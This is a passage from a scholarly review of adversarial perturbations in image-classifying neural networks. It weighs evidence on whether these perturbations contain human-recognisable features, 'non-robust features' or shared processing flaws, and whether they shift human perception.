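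Several checks make it unlikely that the averaging procedure created the outlines. The outlines also appeared without the random noise, though less distinctly. Two attack methods that use trial and error instead of gradients produced them too, although computing demands limited those tests to 40 and 10 photographs. Menn and colleagues also avoided clipping the altered images to the valid range of pixel values, because they found that clipping alone can make a perturbation resemble its photograph.

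To test whether people could recognise the patterns, the researchers turned them back into positives and adjusted their brightness and contrast to match ordinary photographs. Four groups of twelve people each labelled 50 patterns from a list of 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst scorer in each group, participants averaged 80.7 per cent correct.

This is strong evidence that the averaged perturbations contain recognisable information about the original class. But participants saw the perturbations magnified, with their sign reversed, and without the photograph an attack would add them to. Participants were also not tested on perturbations from single networks. Menn and colleagues tested another network, VGG-16, on those, and it scored about 5 per cent, compared with between 38 and 56 per cent on the averaged ones. Since VGG-16 did much worse than people on the averaged perturbations,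 its low score on the single-network ones doesn't show that people would recognise nothing in them.

Averaging also makes shared content look more prominent than it is in any one perturbation. Suppose each perturbation is a pattern common to all the networks plus noise that is independent across networks. Averaging over m networks leaves the pattern unchanged and divides the noise by √m, which is about 16 for 270 networks. A pattern one-sixteenth as strong as the noise in each perturbation would then be about as strong as the noise in the average. Real networks resemble each other, so the noise would shrink less, but a clear outline in the average could still be a small part of each perturbation.

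For the same reason, averaging would remove most traces of the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out causes other than recognisable features.

### Whether the recognisable part does the work

A recognisable outline could be a by-product that contributes little to the attack. To check this, Menn and colleagues kept only the direction of each pixel change in a perturbation and set every change to the same size, about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They added the result to the photographs and measured how often networks outside the set of 270 still gave the correct label. The ranges below cover three attack methods.

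| Added to the photograph | Correct answers by the test networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random changes of the same size | 82.0% |
| One network's perturbation | 63.3–77.0% |
| Averaged perturbation | 13.2–19.7% |
| Averaged perturbation, object only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, background only | 60.6–69.0% |

The row for one network's perturbation excludes the attacked network, which the perturbation fooled almost every time. The averaged perturbation was much more effective on unfamiliar networks than a perturbation from one network, so the content that the networks share must contribute a lot to misleading them.

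For the last two rows, the researchers used outlines drawn by human annotators to separate the object from its background. The object took up less of the picture than the background, yet changes confined to it lowered accuracy far more. In a version without the added noise, the researchers increased the changes to about 26 steps. Accuracy fell to 11.3 per cent when the changes were confined to the object, but levelled off above 60 per cent when they were confined to the background.

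Menn and colleagues conclude that human-identifiable features are a key factor in fooling networks. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because they counted everything inside the object's outline as a human-identifiable feature. If a network relies mainly on the object, any well-aimed perturbation there will disrupt its classifications more than one elsewhere, whether or not people can recognise anything in it. A better test would compare recognisable and unrecognisable patterns inside the same outline.

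People and networks can also respond to different things in the same pattern. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many different photographs, computed on networks that learn to match images with captions. The attacks had no target class, yet the patterns contained shapes that looked meaningful to people, and these shapes became clearer as the researchers attacked more networks. People saw significantly different things in the patterns than the networks recognised. The patterns also reflected the networks' training data. For example, patterns computed on networks trained on satellite and aerial images resembled such images. Recognisable content can therefore come from what a network has learned without causing its answer.

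### Tiger stripes and a cock's crest

To show the generation effect, in which a targeted attack adds features of the target class, Menn and colleagues pushed a photograph of a Siamese cat towards "tiger", averaging over the networks as before. The cat's fur and blue eyes turned orange, and its stripes became more pronounced. When they pushed a hen towards "cock", its crest grew larger and redder, its feathers became brighter, and a green patch appeared below its head.

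The feature explanation requires category features like these, but the only evidence for them is examples. Menn and colleagues did not ask participants to identify the added features, and the 80.7 per cent figure concerns only masking. To make the changes visible, the researchers amplified them until the largest reached half of the full brightness range, or about 128 steps. The paired experiments with people allowed changes of at most 16 steps.

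They also chose target classes close to the original ones, because different networks are then more likely to produce the same features. To turn a hen into a cock, for example, most networks will enlarge the crest. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so different networks produce different features, which tend to cancel out in the average. Participants in the paired experiments judged pictures such as an omelette pushed towards "cat", which is more like turning a car into a snake.

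The cancelling may be more of a problem for the averaging method than for the human experiments. Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations produced separately by each network. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks jointly, so the search could find one way of making the omelette cat-like that worked on all six. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that joint attacks can do this. They attacked up to 64 networks together at ε = 8, pushing 100 photographs towards "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird". Each time they doubled the number of attacked networks, the attack's success on other networks rose by a roughly constant amount, and the perturbations looked more like the target.

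Liu and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves, without participants. In a related test, they attacked image encoders and asked commercial AI systems to describe the altered pictures. GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 58 per cent of the pictures pushed towards "cat" at ε = 8 and in 99 per cent at ε = 16. For pictures pushed towards "car", it mentioned a car in only 22 per cent and 52 per cent at the same values. The researchers treat such descriptions as a sign that the attack has inserted features of the target. But a system fooled through a flaw would also mention a cat, so the test shows how well the perturbations transfer, not whether they contain anything a person would call a cat.

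Their work also suggests that most of what a single network contributes is not shared with other networks. When they averaged gradients in the usual way, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other as the ensemble grew, until the search stalled, so they needed a search method that favours agreement between networks. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks mostly lack meaning and point in random directions. The perturbations in the human experiments came from ensembles of six and ten networks, so they may well contain both shared features and much that is specific to those networks.

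### Edges and the choice between two kinds of network

Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to linking the content of perturbations to human choices. They compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network passes small filters over the whole picture and combines their outputs layer by layer. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. They trained both kinds on the same images, and the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3 and 86.6 per cent.

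The first test repeated Experiment 4, in which people compare copies of an image pushed towards two different classes, using perturbations from convolutional and self-attention networks. People made the predicted choice 51.5 per cent of the time for the convolutional networks and 52.5 per cent for the self-attention networks. Both results were above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

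In Experiment 5, 396 participants saw two copies of one photograph, both pushed towards the same class (cat, dog, bird or bottle) at ε = 16. One perturbation came from the convolutional networks and the other from the self-attention networks. When choosing which copy looked more like that class, participants picked the self-attention copy 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

The researchers considered shape as an explanation. On test images whose texture and shape suggest different categories, the self-attention model classified by shape more often than the convolutional one, 46.9 against 41.7 per cent of the time. Its perturbations also seemed to follow the edges in the photograph. To measure this, they smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes noise but keeps strong edges, ran a standard edge detector, and counted the edge elements. The self-attention model's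 perturbations contained significantly more of them.

The correlation between this edge count and people's preferences is weak, at 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). Its square is about 0.03, so differences in edge strength account for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in how the pairs rank by preference. Chance variation in people's answers lowers any such correlation, but if the answers were spread evenly, each pair received about 90, which is probably enough to reveal a close relationship if there was one.

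A count of edges also doesn't show what the edges depict. If the perturbation follows edges already in the photograph, it may be sharpening or breaking up the outline of an omelette without adding any part of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues had seen both kinds of change in their pictures. More edges are therefore evidence that people respond to structure in the perturbation, but only weak evidence that the structure belongs to the target class.

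The preference in Experiment 5 is also surprisingly large. On the d′ scale, the earlier results of 51.5 and 52.5 per cent correspond to about 0.05 and 0.09. If people had chosen the copy with more evidence for a cat, that difference of 0.04 would have given the self-attention copy about 51 per cent of the choices, but it received 60 to 63 per cent. The experiments may have differed in perturbation limits and photographs, which could explain part of the gap. People may also have liked something about the self-attention copies that had little to do with cats.

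Experiment 5 could not rule out a general preference for crisper or more structured pictures because, unlike Experiment 4, it did not show the same pair with opposite questions. Both copies were pushed towards the same class, so such a preference would have produced the same result. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, which rules out a preference for either of those but not a preference for edges.

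The earlier experiments provided no evidence that conspicuous perturbations influenced people more than subtle ones. An index of structural similarity, which compares local patterns in the original and altered pictures at several scales, measured how conspicuous the perturbations were. The effect did grow with the perturbation limit, and larger perturbations are easier to see, so the result presumably applies to perturbations of similar size.

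If people's choices depended on clearly visible additions, such as a patch of fur in the sky, the most visible perturbations should have had the most influence. The check is evidence against that version of the feature explanation. It is weaker evidence against faint features in the right place, because the index measures how much a picture has changed, regardless of meaning. A little shading that makes two mushrooms look like eyes would barely affect the index.

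### How much of the human effect these features could explain

Masking could explain a good part of some results, such as the extra "dog" answers in the brief cat-or-dog task. In Experiment 2, one copy of a cat picture was pushed away from "cat", a kind of attack that usually produces masking, and the other copy may have had its cat features strengthened. The preference in that experiment therefore doesn't require features of a new category.

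Features already in the photographs cannot explain the preference in Experiments 3 and 4, because those photographs did not show the category that people were looking for. The preference must come from something the perturbation adds, but there is much less direct evidence that these additions are recognisable. That evidence consists of enlarged examples between similar classes, researchers' impressions of their own images, and a weak correlation with edges that may not belong to the target.

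Even faint category features could explain the effect, since people made the predicted choice only 52 per cent of the time at ε = 2. A trace of fur too weak for anyone to name could be enough to produce so small a shift. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that people's category judgements stay highly stable under small perturbations from standard networks, although small perturbations from robust networks disrupt them strongly. Standard networks therefore appear to add little that people can use.

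Response times in the 2018 experiment are further indirect evidence. When neither answer was right, people's faster responses were significantly biased towards the target class, but their slowest were not. When one answer was right, people tended to respond more slowly to perturbed pictures than to the controls, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that features of the target class compete with those of the original when the original is one of the answers, and make the choice easier when it isn't. The pattern is consistent with added features, but masking could also slow people down on a picture of a cat, and a shared flaw could speed up their choices on an aeroplane.

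None of these results shows how much of the effect on people comes from recognisable features. To measure this, researchers would have to separate a perturbation into parts, such as edges, textures and the remainder, and test how each part affects people's choices. Recent studies have come close but have not done this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a preliminary attempt to describe a large vision network's response to adversarial images in terms of its internal features, but it covers only networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, not people's choices. Reznik and colleagues tested 60 people on 1,008 images about which pairs of robust networks disagreed, but an image generator produced each image as a whole, so there was no original photograph from which to separate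 a perturbation.

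## The non-robust features account and what it implies for people

Ilyas and colleagues call the brittle but predictive patterns that networks use "non-robust features." On their account, attacks can succeed by reversing these patterns. If human vision uses some of the same patterns, people's shifted choices could be a weak response to real evidence.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are only two categories, and the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They rescale every feature so that it averages zero over all images and has a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

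E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E is the average over ordinary images, and a larger ρ means that the feature predicts the label better. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it with a permitted change to the image. The researcher decides which changes are permitted, usually all those below a certain size.

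A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to assign a category. Standard training rewards only correct answers, so it does not favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

### Ten thousand weak clues

A non-robust feature can consist of many clues that are each almost useless alone. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced a model of such a feature, and a simplified version is easy to calculate.

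Suppose an image consists of 10,000 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each value averages +0.02 in pictures of dogs and −0.02 in pictures of cats. Someone who judged by a single value would be right 50.8 per cent of the time. The sum of all the values, however, averages 200 for dogs and has a standard deviation of only 100, because independent variations largely cancel out. A classifier that answers "dog" whenever the sum is positive is therefore right in

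Φ( 200 / 100 ) = Φ(2) = 97.7 per cent

of cases. Now an attacker moves every value by 0.04 towards "cat", a twenty-fifth of its normal variation. The sum for dogs now averages −200, and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent.

The sum fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. After rescaling, its usefulness is 0.89 on ordinary images and −0.89 under attack. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows that if a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, its usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε times its sensitivity to the worst change. He also looked for useful, non-robust features in real photographs of trucks and frogs. None of the simple components he examined was clearly both, but he could construct such a feature by adding up many non-robust components that each predicted the label weakly.

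A person looking at the dog would have better evidence, such as the shape of its ears. Suppose this strong clue averages +3 for dogs and −3 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 from look to look. Suppose also that the person divides the sum of the 10,000 weak values by 100 and gives the result one-hundredth of the strong clue's weight. A network trained only for accuracy would give that result two-thirds of the strong clue's weight, because this combination produces the fewest mistakes. The table shows how often the person and the network would each recognise a dog if the attacker changed only the weak values.

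| Change to each weak value | Network with weak values only | Network with both clues | Observer who barely uses the weak values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.98% | 99.87% |
| 0.04 towards "cat" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 99.86% |
| 0.10 towards "cat" | 0.0% | 2.6% | 99.82% |

The larger attack overturns the answers of both networks and hardly affects the observer, although all three use the same weak evidence.

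A forced choice can still reveal the small weight that the observer gives the weak values. The observer might see two copies of a picture of an omelette, which has no ears, with every weak value raised by 0.04 in one copy and lowered by 0.04 in the other. The weak totals then differ by 8 and the observer's impressions by 0.08. By the d′ formula used earlier for the human results, the observer will choose the predicted copy 52.3 per cent of the time. This is close to the 52 per cent that people scored at ε = 2, but the match depends on the weight being one-hundredth. The calculation shows that the same evidence can determine a network's answer but have only a small effect on a person's.

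Nobody knows how much weight human vision gives to these faint patterns. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that networks with standard training give some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarially trained networks rely mainly on a few strongly correlated pixels. Training can therefore change how much a system relies on weak clues in the same images.

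### Training a network on wrong labels

The main evidence that real perturbations contain useful features is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and assigned each training picture a target class. They perturbed the picture until a standard network gave that answer, then replaced the correct label with the target. Spread evenly, the changes would have moved each colour value by little more than two steps out of 255. A person would see a cat labelled "dog", a ship labelled "frog", and so on.

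The researchers then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with larger ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
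| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 or 11 per cent accuracy. With random targets, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 dogs kept the label "dog" by chance, but pictures of every other class were just as likely to be labelled "dog". With fixed targets, no dog had the correct label. In both versions, the networks must have learned to recognise dogs mainly from the perturbations.

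The version with fixed targets has lower accuracy but is more convincing. In this version, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled something else. A network could do well in training by recognising cats in the normal way and labelling them dogs, but it would then label every real cat in the test photographs a dog and score close to zero. The network's accuracy was 43.7 per cent, so it often relied on the perturbation, even though the visible animal predicted the training labels just as well.

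This account also explains why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same useful patterns, so reversing a pattern for one reverses it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones most often fooled by them after normal training. Five designs make this a modest test, but the result matches the account's prediction.

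### Other things the retrained networks may have learned

The retrained networks may have learned from robust features as well. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, and a network may learn from the shift. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to its critics, gives the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can change it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. If the targets are random, the feature has no overall relation to the new labels before the attack. Afterwards it is 0.1 higher than before in pictures labelled "cat" and 0.1 lower in those labelled "dog". A network can learn this slight relation and then do well on real cats, for which the feature is at full strength.

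Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect. He took ten features from a simple robust classifier, verified mathematically that small perturbations could not reverse them, and trained a new classifier on them alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that matches the figure for the ImageNet set, and the published CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. Measured against the CIFAR-10 figure, the ten features account for about a quarter of the accuracy above guessing. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak more.

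With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing, because the robust features still indicated the original class and learning from them led to wrong answers. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed-target version partly to deal with leakage.

Another proposal, from Eric Wallace in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the second network may simply be copying the first, since the new labels are in effect the first network's predictions. This process is known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a mediocre network that might label every greenish picture a frog, including a horse on grass. A second network trained on those labels would learn that green means frog and do better than chance on real photographs. Engstrom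 and colleagues accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation, because copying the first network's predictions helps with real photographs only if those predictions rely on useful features, such as the color green for frogs.

Menn and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Because their averaged perturbations contained shapes and textures that people can identify, they suggest that the retrained networks learned from those. They didn't retrain networks on the recognisable part alone, so the size of its contribution is unknown. Their suggestion also fits the formal definition of a non-robust feature. A trace of fur so faint that a perturbation can add or remove it meets that definition, even though people recognise fur when the trace is stronger.

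### Patterns that fit the definition but carry no evidence

The formal definition includes features that few people would want to call evidence. Goh constructed one by combining a good detector of dogs' ears with a strong response to meaningless static. The combined feature still predicts the label because it detects ears, but an attacker can easily reverse it because it responds so strongly to the static. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although the pattern the attacker adds has nothing to do with dogs. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images and fails only on altered ones.

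A flaw shared by people and networks could also meet the definition. Both might have an ear detector that is generally reliable but goes wrong on a certain kind of static. Showing that a feature is useful and non-robust therefore doesn't show that perturbing it adds evidence for the category.

The experiment with fixed targets distinguishes useful features from meaningless static better than the definition does. If attacks added only meaningless static, each relabelled picture of a cat would show a clearly visible cat with the label "dog". The retrained network would learn nothing from the static that helped with real photographs, and it would call real cats dogs. Engstrom and colleagues use this point to defend the account, but they accept the need for a better definition.

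Nakkiran produced almost exactly that failure. He designed perturbations not to transfer, then retrained networks on them with each class relabelled as the next one on the list. The first column of results shows accuracy when the correct answer is what the photograph shows, and the second shows accuracy when it is the next class on the list, which a network would choose if it had learned to call the visible objects by the wrong names.

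| Perturbations in the training pictures (ε = 8) | Correct by the true labels | Correct by the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new networks therefore learned almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations. With the ordinary attack, the retrained networks learned something true from the perturbations but relied more on the visible objects. When he limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, they relied more on the perturbations, with 33.2 per cent correct by the true labels and 27.3 per cent by the shifted ones. Which kind of feature the networks rely on more thus depends on the attack.

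He also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the images contain no non-robust features. He used an artificial task in which each image was all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations. But a standard network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny perturbation. The network was robust if training was stopped early.

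Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs would not end adversarial vulnerability, because the useful but brittle features would remain. Because such bugs exist, an attack's success is weaker evidence of what the perturbation contains. Transfer and retraining provide better evidence.

### Does brittle mean incomprehensible?

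In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Their definition does not imply that brittle features are incomprehensible, because it refers only to images, labels and permitted changes, not to whether people can see, name or use a feature.

The fact that people still recognise the cat after the attack shows only that enough of the evidence survived to keep their answer the same. It doesn't show that the features they use must have survived, which seems to be the reasoning behind the word. The observer in the worked example uses all 10,000 clues that the attack reverses, and still recognises 99.86 per cent of dogs. Buckner asks whether people would use non-robust features to categorise things if they could recognise those features. The example suggests that people might use some without recognising them.

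Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on which changes are permitted. At ε = 2, an attacker cannot erase a cat's whiskers if they stand out against a dark background, but may well erase faint ones. At ε = 32, an attacker can give a cat a hint of a muzzle, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their dog-like cat. As the limit grows, more of the features people ordinarily rely on become non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a human element here, since people choose which pictures count as similar. It is therefore odd to treat a feature's non-robustness as a sign that people cannot perceive it.

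In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from their finest detail alone, which people cannot interpret when they see it by itself. But that detail may still help people when they see it as part of a whole picture.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether non-robust features are pieces of things that people recognise. A network might respond to a few pixels of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Those pixels would be unrecognisable on their own and easy to change, but they would still be part of a meaningful object. Or the network might respond to statistical quirks of the photo collection that are unrelated to noses or whiskers.

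To find out, they trained networks on pictures relabelled with fixed targets, which teach a network to use non-robust features and make robust ones misleading. They then tested these networks on images made by altering an unrelated photograph until a robust network's internal response matched its response to, say, a dog. In principle, only robust features predict the label in such images. If non-robust features had nothing to do with robust ones, the networks should have scored below chance.

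On CIFAR-10, the networks got 11 to 14 per cent correct, slightly above the 10 per cent expected by chance. On the nine-class ImageNet set, they got 22 to 24 per cent correct, against 11 per cent by chance. Since the robust features pushed the networks towards wrong answers, Springer and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on what the fragments contribute.

Later work casts some doubt on this test, because Crawford and colleagues found that supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. An ordinarily trained network that learned from robust versions of CIFAR-10 pictures was correct only 2.0 per cent of the time under attack at ε = 8, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on it also affected fresh copies of the network, which indicates that the attacks exploited predictive features rather than bugs. The networks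 that Springer and colleagues tested might therefore have detected ordinary non-robust features in the images. Crawford and colleagues prefer an explanation close to that of Springer and colleagues, in which robust features are partly made up of many non-robust ones and the two are hard to separate.

If so, people who recognise a cat by its whiskers are using a collection of small, brittle pieces. An attack on a few of the pieces would only slightly weaken the impression of whiskers. People and networks would then differ partly in how they combine the pieces, and less in which pieces they can detect.

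### From transfer between networks to transfer to people

Elsayed and colleagues had already treated transfer between networks as a clue that perturbations carry information about the target class. The human results may seem to extend the pattern. As an argument that people use non-robust features, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard attacks produce perturbations containing brittle patterns that predict the target class in ordinary photographs.
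2. Systems that learn to recognise the same categories come to use many of the same patterns.
3. These perturbations shift people's choices towards the target class.
4. Therefore people probably use some of these patterns too.

The human experiments support the claim about people's choices. The evidence that perturbations contain predictive patterns comes from the experiments with wrong labels, which used perturbations made with a single network. People saw perturbations made with an ensemble of networks, which should contain at least as much useful information because they favour patterns that several networks share.

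The perturbation limit also matters, because smaller perturbations are more often bugs. On CIFAR-10, 64.3 per cent of successful attacks at ε = 1 scored below 0.1 on the scale of Crawford and colleagues. That share fell to 39.6 per cent at ε = 3, 14.5 per cent at ε = 5 and 0.2 per cent at ε = 8. If larger photographs behave similarly, the smallest perturbations in the human experiments, at ε = 2, may have contained relatively few useful features, which would have given people less to respond to than the effect on the attacked networks suggests. But these percentages can't be applied directly to joint attacks on six networks, which presumably produce fewer bugs.

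Whether different systems learn the same patterns is much less certain. Networks in these studies usually learn from similar photographs with the same list of labels, and people do not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing the learning method. They made one set of pictures containing only the features used by a standard network, and another containing only those used by a robust network. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels at this stage, the network learned to match two altered versions of a picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. Finally, they tested whether a simple classifier could identify the category from what each network had learned.

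Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with full pictures, and took the worst result of the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. The corresponding figures were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823, in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which used labels throughout. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even if they had the same design, but transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels.

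Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of learning. They compare them with a "backdoor", a meaningless mark planted in training pictures to make a network associate it with a label. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because nobody planted the non-robust features and they predict the labels of untouched photographs. They also become less useful in the new settings, but not necessarily useless. With ten classes, guessing would give a score of 0.307 only if accuracy on the full pictures were no more than 33 per cent.

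The finding still weakens the argument about people considerably. People presumably do much of their visual learning without labels, so they may have little chance to learn the patterns that networks learn from labelled photographs. If so, adversarial images should transfer only weakly to people, and their effect on people is indeed far smaller than their effect on networks.

Medical images suggest another reason why people might give brittle patterns little weight. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with wrong labels on five collections, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. Networks trained only on perturbations reached 59.24 per cent accuracy on the tissue samples, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on a two-way pneumonia task. However, the researchers chose the target labels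 at random, so leakage of robust features may explain some of this accuracy, at least on the tissue samples.

Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On ordinary tissue images, the standard network scored 88.55 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.08. When the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, averaging 45.78 per cent against 24.89. A visual system that has to work in fog, at dusk and at varying distances would benefit from relying less on patterns that such changes destroy. But the study tested networks on images 32 pixels wide, so this is only a plausible account of how human vision came to differ.

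Even if people learn some of the same brittle patterns, their choices may have shifted because the perturbations also moved robust features slightly. Most of the human experiments resemble the version with random targets, in which such leakage is possible. A picture of an omelette contains no cat and no truck, so nothing visible opposes a faint push toward either one. Suppose the observer in the worked example ignores all 10,000 weak values and judges only by the strong clue of ear shape. If the attacker raises that clue by 0.04 in one copy of the omelette and lowers it by 0.04 in the other, the observer's impressions of the two copies differ by 0.08. The observer then chooses the predicted copy 52.3 per cent of the time, the same rate as when the weak values produced the difference.

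A photograph of a cat pushed towards "dog" looks more like the version with fixed targets, because its visible features oppose the push. But the safeguard for retrained networks doesn't apply to people. In the relabelled pictures, a weakened cat feature still indicates "cat", so a network that learned to match it to the new label would give wrong answers on the test. A person who glimpses the cat already knows what cats look like, so slightly masking a robust cat feature could produce a few more "dog" answers even if non-robust features contributed nothing.

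## The case for a shared flaw in visual processing

Anyone who argues that human vision and the networks share a processing flaw has to explain where the error occurs and why people hardly ever notice it. The most developed version of this argument draws on the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues and places the error in the first moments of seeing.

### An early error that feedback corrects

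Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas, each responding to more complex patterns than the one before. Vision scientists call this first pass feedforward processing. Lateral connections within each area and feedback from later areas to earlier ones then refine the result. The networks in these experiments use only feedforward processing.

The first sweep of visual processing may make some of the same mistakes as an artificial neural network, and feedback may normally correct them within a moment. If so, a burst of random patterns 63 milliseconds after the picture appears would interrupt the correction, and the mistakes would show up in people's answers. This would explain why perturbations computed on feedforward networks affect people and why nobody notices such mistakes in daily life.

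Two results from 2018 seem to fit the idea of a shared flaw. The effect appeared to fade when people looked for longer, and when both answers were wrong, people reliably favoured the target class only in their quick responses. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that lateral and feedback connections are relevant to human robustness, but offered two interpretations. These connections may correct errors, making people more robust when they have unlimited time. Or people may remain highly vulnerable even then, but to perturbations that a network without feedback cannot produce.

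However, the effect can fade without any correction. Suppose that in a brief look the evidence for "cat" averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the perturbation lowers the average to 0.8. If people answer "dog" whenever the evidence is negative, the perturbation raises their error rate from Φ(−1) (15.9 per cent) to Φ(−0.8) (21.2 per cent). Suppose that a longer look makes both the cat and the perturbation four times as clear relative to the random variation. The error rates become Φ(−4) (0.003 per cent) without the perturbation and Φ(−3.2) (0.07 per cent) with it. The perturbation still cancels a fifth of the evidence for the cat, but an experiment of ordinary size would not detect this in the error rates. The calculation is the same whether the perturbation works through real dog features or through a flaw.

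### Whether the effect depends on haste

The evidence that the effect fades is also thin. Thirteen people judged the spider picture at length in an email survey after the experiment. For the other pictures, Elsayed and colleagues invited readers to look for themselves. Checks like these show that people can still name the spider, but they could not reveal a slight remaining pull towards "snake".

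In later experiments without a time limit, the perturbations still biased people's choices, both in the cat-or-dog task and in comparisons of two copies of an image at ε = 2. If feedback corrects the early mistakes, it does so only partly. A defender of the feedforward account can accept this, but must then give up the account's most distinctive prediction, that the effect depends on how long people have to look.

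Longer viewing allows eye movements as well as feedback. The pictures in the 2018 experiment covered about 14 degrees of the visual field, but the eye resolves fine detail only in the central 5 degrees or so, and 63 milliseconds is too short to move the gaze. Someone with more time can look at the ears, the muzzle and the outline in turn. *Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026) reviews the idea that this uneven resolution helps to protect people from adversarial images. Several networks with a simulated centre of gaze withstood attacks better than comparable networks without one. The review treats the idea as an open hypothesis, but it means any benefit of long viewing could come from eye movements instead of feedback.

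The response times are hard to interpret. Elsayed and colleagues sorted the responses into thirds by speed. On the feedforward account, fast responses rely on the uncorrected first sweep, while slow ones benefit from feedback. But every response followed the same brief picture and the same mask, so if the mask prevented correction, it should have done so for slow responses too. A significant result in one third and a non-significant result in another also do not establish that the two differ, since each third contains few trials and the preference is small.

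Differences in perturbation strength between pictures could produce the same pattern without feedback. For example, the target class might attract 70 per cent of choices on a third of the pictures and 50 per cent on the rest. People are likely to answer sooner when a picture gives them a reason to choose. If the first group accounts for half of the fastest responses but only a sixth of the slowest, people would choose the target 60 per cent of the time when they are fast and 53 per cent when they are slow.

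Elsayed and colleagues likewise suggest that greater confidence explains the quick answers. People were quickest with spiders and snakes, the pair with the strongest pull, and slowest with broccoli and cabbage, the pair with the weakest. The researchers report a correlation of −1 between response time and pull, but they calculated it from only three pairs of answers.

### Different networks, similar images

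If people and networks share a flaw because their wiring is similar, networks with less brain-like wiring should produce perturbations that affect people less. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by repeating their two-question experiment with convolutional and self-attention networks. Convolutional networks imitate the organisation of the visual cortex, while self-attention networks use operations over the whole picture that have no counterpart there.

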